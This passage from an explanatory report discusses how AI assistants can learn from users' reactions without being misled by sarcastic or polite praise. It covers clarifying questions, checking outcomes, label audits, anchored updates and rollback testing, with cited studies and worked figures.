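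That wording works whether the user is being sarcastic, is being polite or hasn't opened the file yet. It also contains only one question. According to *LHAW* (2026), the most common fault in models' clarifying questions was combining several questions into one.

#### What asking costs

Asking too many questions burdens users and doesn't necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose.

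Asking only about apparent praise would keep the number of questions low. In the earlier WildChat example, 134 of 10,000 follow-ups were apparent praise, so the assistant would add a question after 1.3% of follow-ups. But only 34 of the 134 were false, and the other 100 questions would go to users who had been sincere. Asking about a random fifth of the 134 would take about 27 questions and still let a developer estimate, over time, how much praise is false. Neither approach would reach users who gave up politely and left.

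Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person got three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

People who had answered the questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. A system learning from these users would therefore more often receive sincere approval of bad answers.

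Those questions came before the answer. A question that sends the user back to check the result might have the opposite effect, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that. Such a question would still leave many errors undiscovered. In their pilot study, only 6 of 21 people noticed a broken requirement, and only one noticed a factual error.

### Checking the reaction against what happened

Tests, edits, returns and repeated requests can show whether an answer worked without relying on the user's tone. Kongsilp points out that politeness doesn't hide what users do, because a shopper who gives up politely still leaves without buying anything. The idea is still a proposal, since none of the shopping runs used actions for learning.

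Some of the evidence lies outside the conversation. Shaikh and colleagues found that, among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or correcting an instruction from the previous 30 minutes. A system that looks at each conversation separately would miss this. If a user writes "Perfect, thanks!" and starts a new chat ten minutes later with the same request, the thanks probably wasn't a judgment of the answer.

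The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often it follows failures than successes. Suppose users restart after 30% of failures and 5% of successes. A restart then multiplies the odds of failure by 30/5, or six. In the earlier example, "great job" divided those odds by six, so a restart would cancel the praise. The absence of a restart multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so it is only weak evidence of success. A system that treats every answer without a restart as good would reward 70% of failures.

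Behaviour has other biases. A shopper may return good shoes because they don't fit, an expert may edit a sound draft more heavily than a beginner edits a poor one, and someone may repeat a request to see another version. Kongsilp notes that search engine research handles a similar problem by treating clicks as relative preferences. A developer could likewise compare how heavily users edit two answers to similar requests, rather than treating every edit as a sign of failure.

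The most direct safeguard is to check the work itself. A program can run code against tests, query a booking database or compare the old and new versions of a file. Its mistakes have different causes from those of the language model that interprets users' reactions. If that model takes half of all sarcastic praise literally, and a file check independently catches 80% of the failures behind the praise, only 10% of the praise gets past both. A second language model reading the same words would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

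A language model that inspects the answer instead is more independent, but it can be less reliable on the errors where feedback is most useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a corrected answer and an uncorrected one. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error by itself, but 72% of the time when it needed feedback to do so.

Even an accurate check of the outcome doesn't show whether the model should repeat the behaviour, so harmful requests need a separate check.

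### Requiring agreement among users

Before training on a reaction, a developer could wait until several users react in the same way to similar answers. This reduces the influence of individual tastes, accidents and people who deliberately give false feedback. The best evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, whose reward models did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. But they varied the number of users and didn't test a rule that required users to agree.

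Requiring several users' reactions to agree filters out misreadings only if the misreadings do not cluster on the same kinds of failure. Suppose five dissatisfied users react to the same kind of failure and the system accepts the majority label. The table shows how often the system would mistake the failure for a success.

| Chance of misreading each user | Chance that the majority label is wrong |
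|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 60% | 68% |

Pooling makes the result worse in the last row. This could happen if a particular failure tends to provoke sarcasm and the reader usually takes that sarcasm literally, because the reader would then make the same mistake with many users whose words agree.

Waiting for agreement among users also delays learning about rare requests, and it can mean that a minority's correct complaint is ignored. For example, a user who writes in Hindi may be the only one to notice that the assistant garbles Hindi names.

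### Auditing the labels

People can check a sample of the reader's labels before training. A random sample of follow-ups would be mostly new requests, so auditors should concentrate on apparent praise. If they check 300 praise labels and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At the WildChat rate, it would take about 22,000 follow-ups to collect 300 praise labels.

They can make the sample richer still by choosing suspicious cases, such as praise followed by a restart or praise for an answer that failed a file check. They then have to weight the results. Suppose 10% of praise labels look suspicious and 60% of those are wrong, while 5% of the rest are wrong. The overall error rate is

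0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10.5%

If auditors checked equal numbers from each group and simply averaged the results, they would get 32.5%.

Error rates should also be calculated separately for each language variety. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested four language models without giving them labelled examples. The best, Phi 4 (2024), correctly classified 60% of messages that mixed Hindi and English, while Llama 3.1 (2024) scored just under 50%, no better than guessing. Both did significantly better in English. A 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, describes a similar gap between varieties of English, with sarcasm especially affected. An overall error rate could therefore look acceptable even if the system that interprets reactions often misreads a smaller group of users.

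The auditors should know the language variety they are judging. *Nek Minit* (2025), a study of sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, used native speakers of each as annotators. An audit should also include both sarcastic and sincere messages. *Nek Minit* tested models only on sarcastic ones, which can show when a model misses sarcasm but not when it wrongly flags a sincere message.

At two minutes a label, 300 labels in each of three language varieties would take 30 hours. A model could do this with less human time, as in Li and colleagues' audit of how their system sorted feedback. A separate model, Qwen3.7-Max (2026), supported about 92% of the "Fix" labels from simulated users and 84% of those from real ones. That suggests real feedback is harder to sort, but a model auditor may make the same mistakes as the system it audits. People make mistakes too, so the hardest cases need the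 user's own explanation.

Audits also supply the error rates for noise-corrected rewards, provided those rates don't vary much between kinds of answer.

### Limiting each update

Developers can limit how far any batch of reactions changes the model. SLIFT, Li and colleagues' system, does this with an anchor, the second term of its loss, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. If that term has weight λ, the best compromise for a word's probability p is

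p ∝ p_H^(1/(1 + λ)) × p_B^(λ/(1 + λ))

where p_H is the original model's probability with the feedback and p_B its probability without it. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a word's log-odds move two thirds of the way towards the feedback.

In the earlier example of the shortened report, the original model gave the heading "Summary" a probability of 0.6 where the table should have been.

| Interpretation of the feedback | Target without an anchor | Target with the anchor |
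|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Praise | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The anchor weakens the false and correct lessons by the same proportion, and the false lesson still moves the model in the wrong direction. But because the anchor is always the original model, repeated training on the same mistake can't keep pushing the target further away.

It isn't clear how much the anchor helps. Qwen3-8B originally scored 82.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Ordinary hindsight training lowered that score to 79.8%, while SLIFT's anchored Generalist raised it to 84.4%. But the Generalist also differed from ordinary training by learning only from the corrections in each message, and Li and colleagues didn't test it without the anchor.

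Kongsilp's results suggest that limiting updates can't make up for a bad judge. The self-judging assistant still declined under several designs meant to prevent it, including one that halved the learning rate every four days and two that froze older adapters while training new ones.

Larger batches would reduce the damage from an isolated mistake. If the system waits for 100 accepted attempts and weights them equally, one user who gave up but was misread as accepting makes up 1% of the batch. At two accepted attempts a day, a single user's assistant would need 50 days to collect that many, while a service with thousands of users could do it in minutes. However, a larger batch doesn't help if the same misreading occurs throughout it.

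### Testing, releasing and rolling back

Held-out tests, which use tasks the model never trains on, can catch a bad update quickly. Kongsilp's tests revealed the first-night collapses the next morning, when scores had fallen from about 13 to between 0 and 3, but Kongsilp used them only to measure the damage. A system that restored the previous version after such a drop might have lost only a day.

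A rollback should restore the earlier model and also remove the examples behind the failed update from the training data. Kongsilp's system replayed recent lessons every night, and the run that collapsed with the third reader stayed at zero for 60 days while replaying its mistakes. Finding the examples to remove requires a record of which reactions went into each version.

The slow decline in the other four runs needs a different test, one that compares each version with the best earlier one. These runs lost roughly one point a day between day 14 and day 60, which is too little to notice from one day to the next but would show up in that comparison. The tests should also cover skills that aren't in the new training data, since the customer-service assistant got worse at telecom tasks even when it trained only on real successes.

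Automated judges are a weak substitute for testing on tasks with a known answer. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash fixed more errors when it had feedback. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the revisions made without feedback in 38% of comparisons and those made with feedback in 27%, with the rest tied. A release test should check that the required table is still in the report before comparing which report reads better.

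After these tests, a developer can give the new version to a small share of users. This catches large changes more easily than small ones. If the share of plans with missing dates doubled from 1% to 2%, a developer would need about 2,300 plans from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The comparison should count missing dates, not complaints. The developer also needs to keep an earlier version ready to restore. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

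### One sarcastic reply, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a shorter report, the assistant deletes a table of prices, and the user replies, "Brilliant, you deleted the one table I needed." The table of safeguards shows how a system with all seven could handle this reply, and whether anyone has tested each one on sarcasm.

| Safeguard | What happens to the reply | Tested on sarcasm? |
|---|---|---|
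| Abstention | The reader ignores "Brilliant" and keeps the complaint about the table | Partly: Qwen3-32B took about half of its own sarcastic examples as approval |
| Asking | The complaint is clear, so the assistant restores the table and asks, "Is anything else missing?" | No |
| Corroboration | A program confirms that the original report had the table and the short one didn't | No |
| Agreement | The system looks for similar complaints from other people who asked for shorter reports | No |
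| Audit | A person checks the label because the message combines praise with a failed file check | Only the detectors: researchers have measured their accuracy in several language varieties |
| Update limit | The example joins a large batch, and an anchor limits the change | No |
| Release check | The new model shortens unseen reports with tables that their owners need, and the old version returns if more tables go missing | No |

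Splitting the message before filtering out unclear feedback preserves its precise description of the fault, which a reader that treats every sarcastic message as unclear would discard. The split can still go wrong, because SLIFT uses only the request and the correction to decide whether a correction is essential. If the request was just "make this shorter", SLIFT might treat the table as optional.

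"Brilliant, exactly what I needed" is harder to label because it contains no explicit complaint to keep. A file check can show that a table is missing, but not whether the user wanted it removed, because the user had asked for something to be cut. The assistant has to ask: "I removed the price table to save space. Do you still need it?" If the user has already closed the window, the system should leave the reaction unlabeled.
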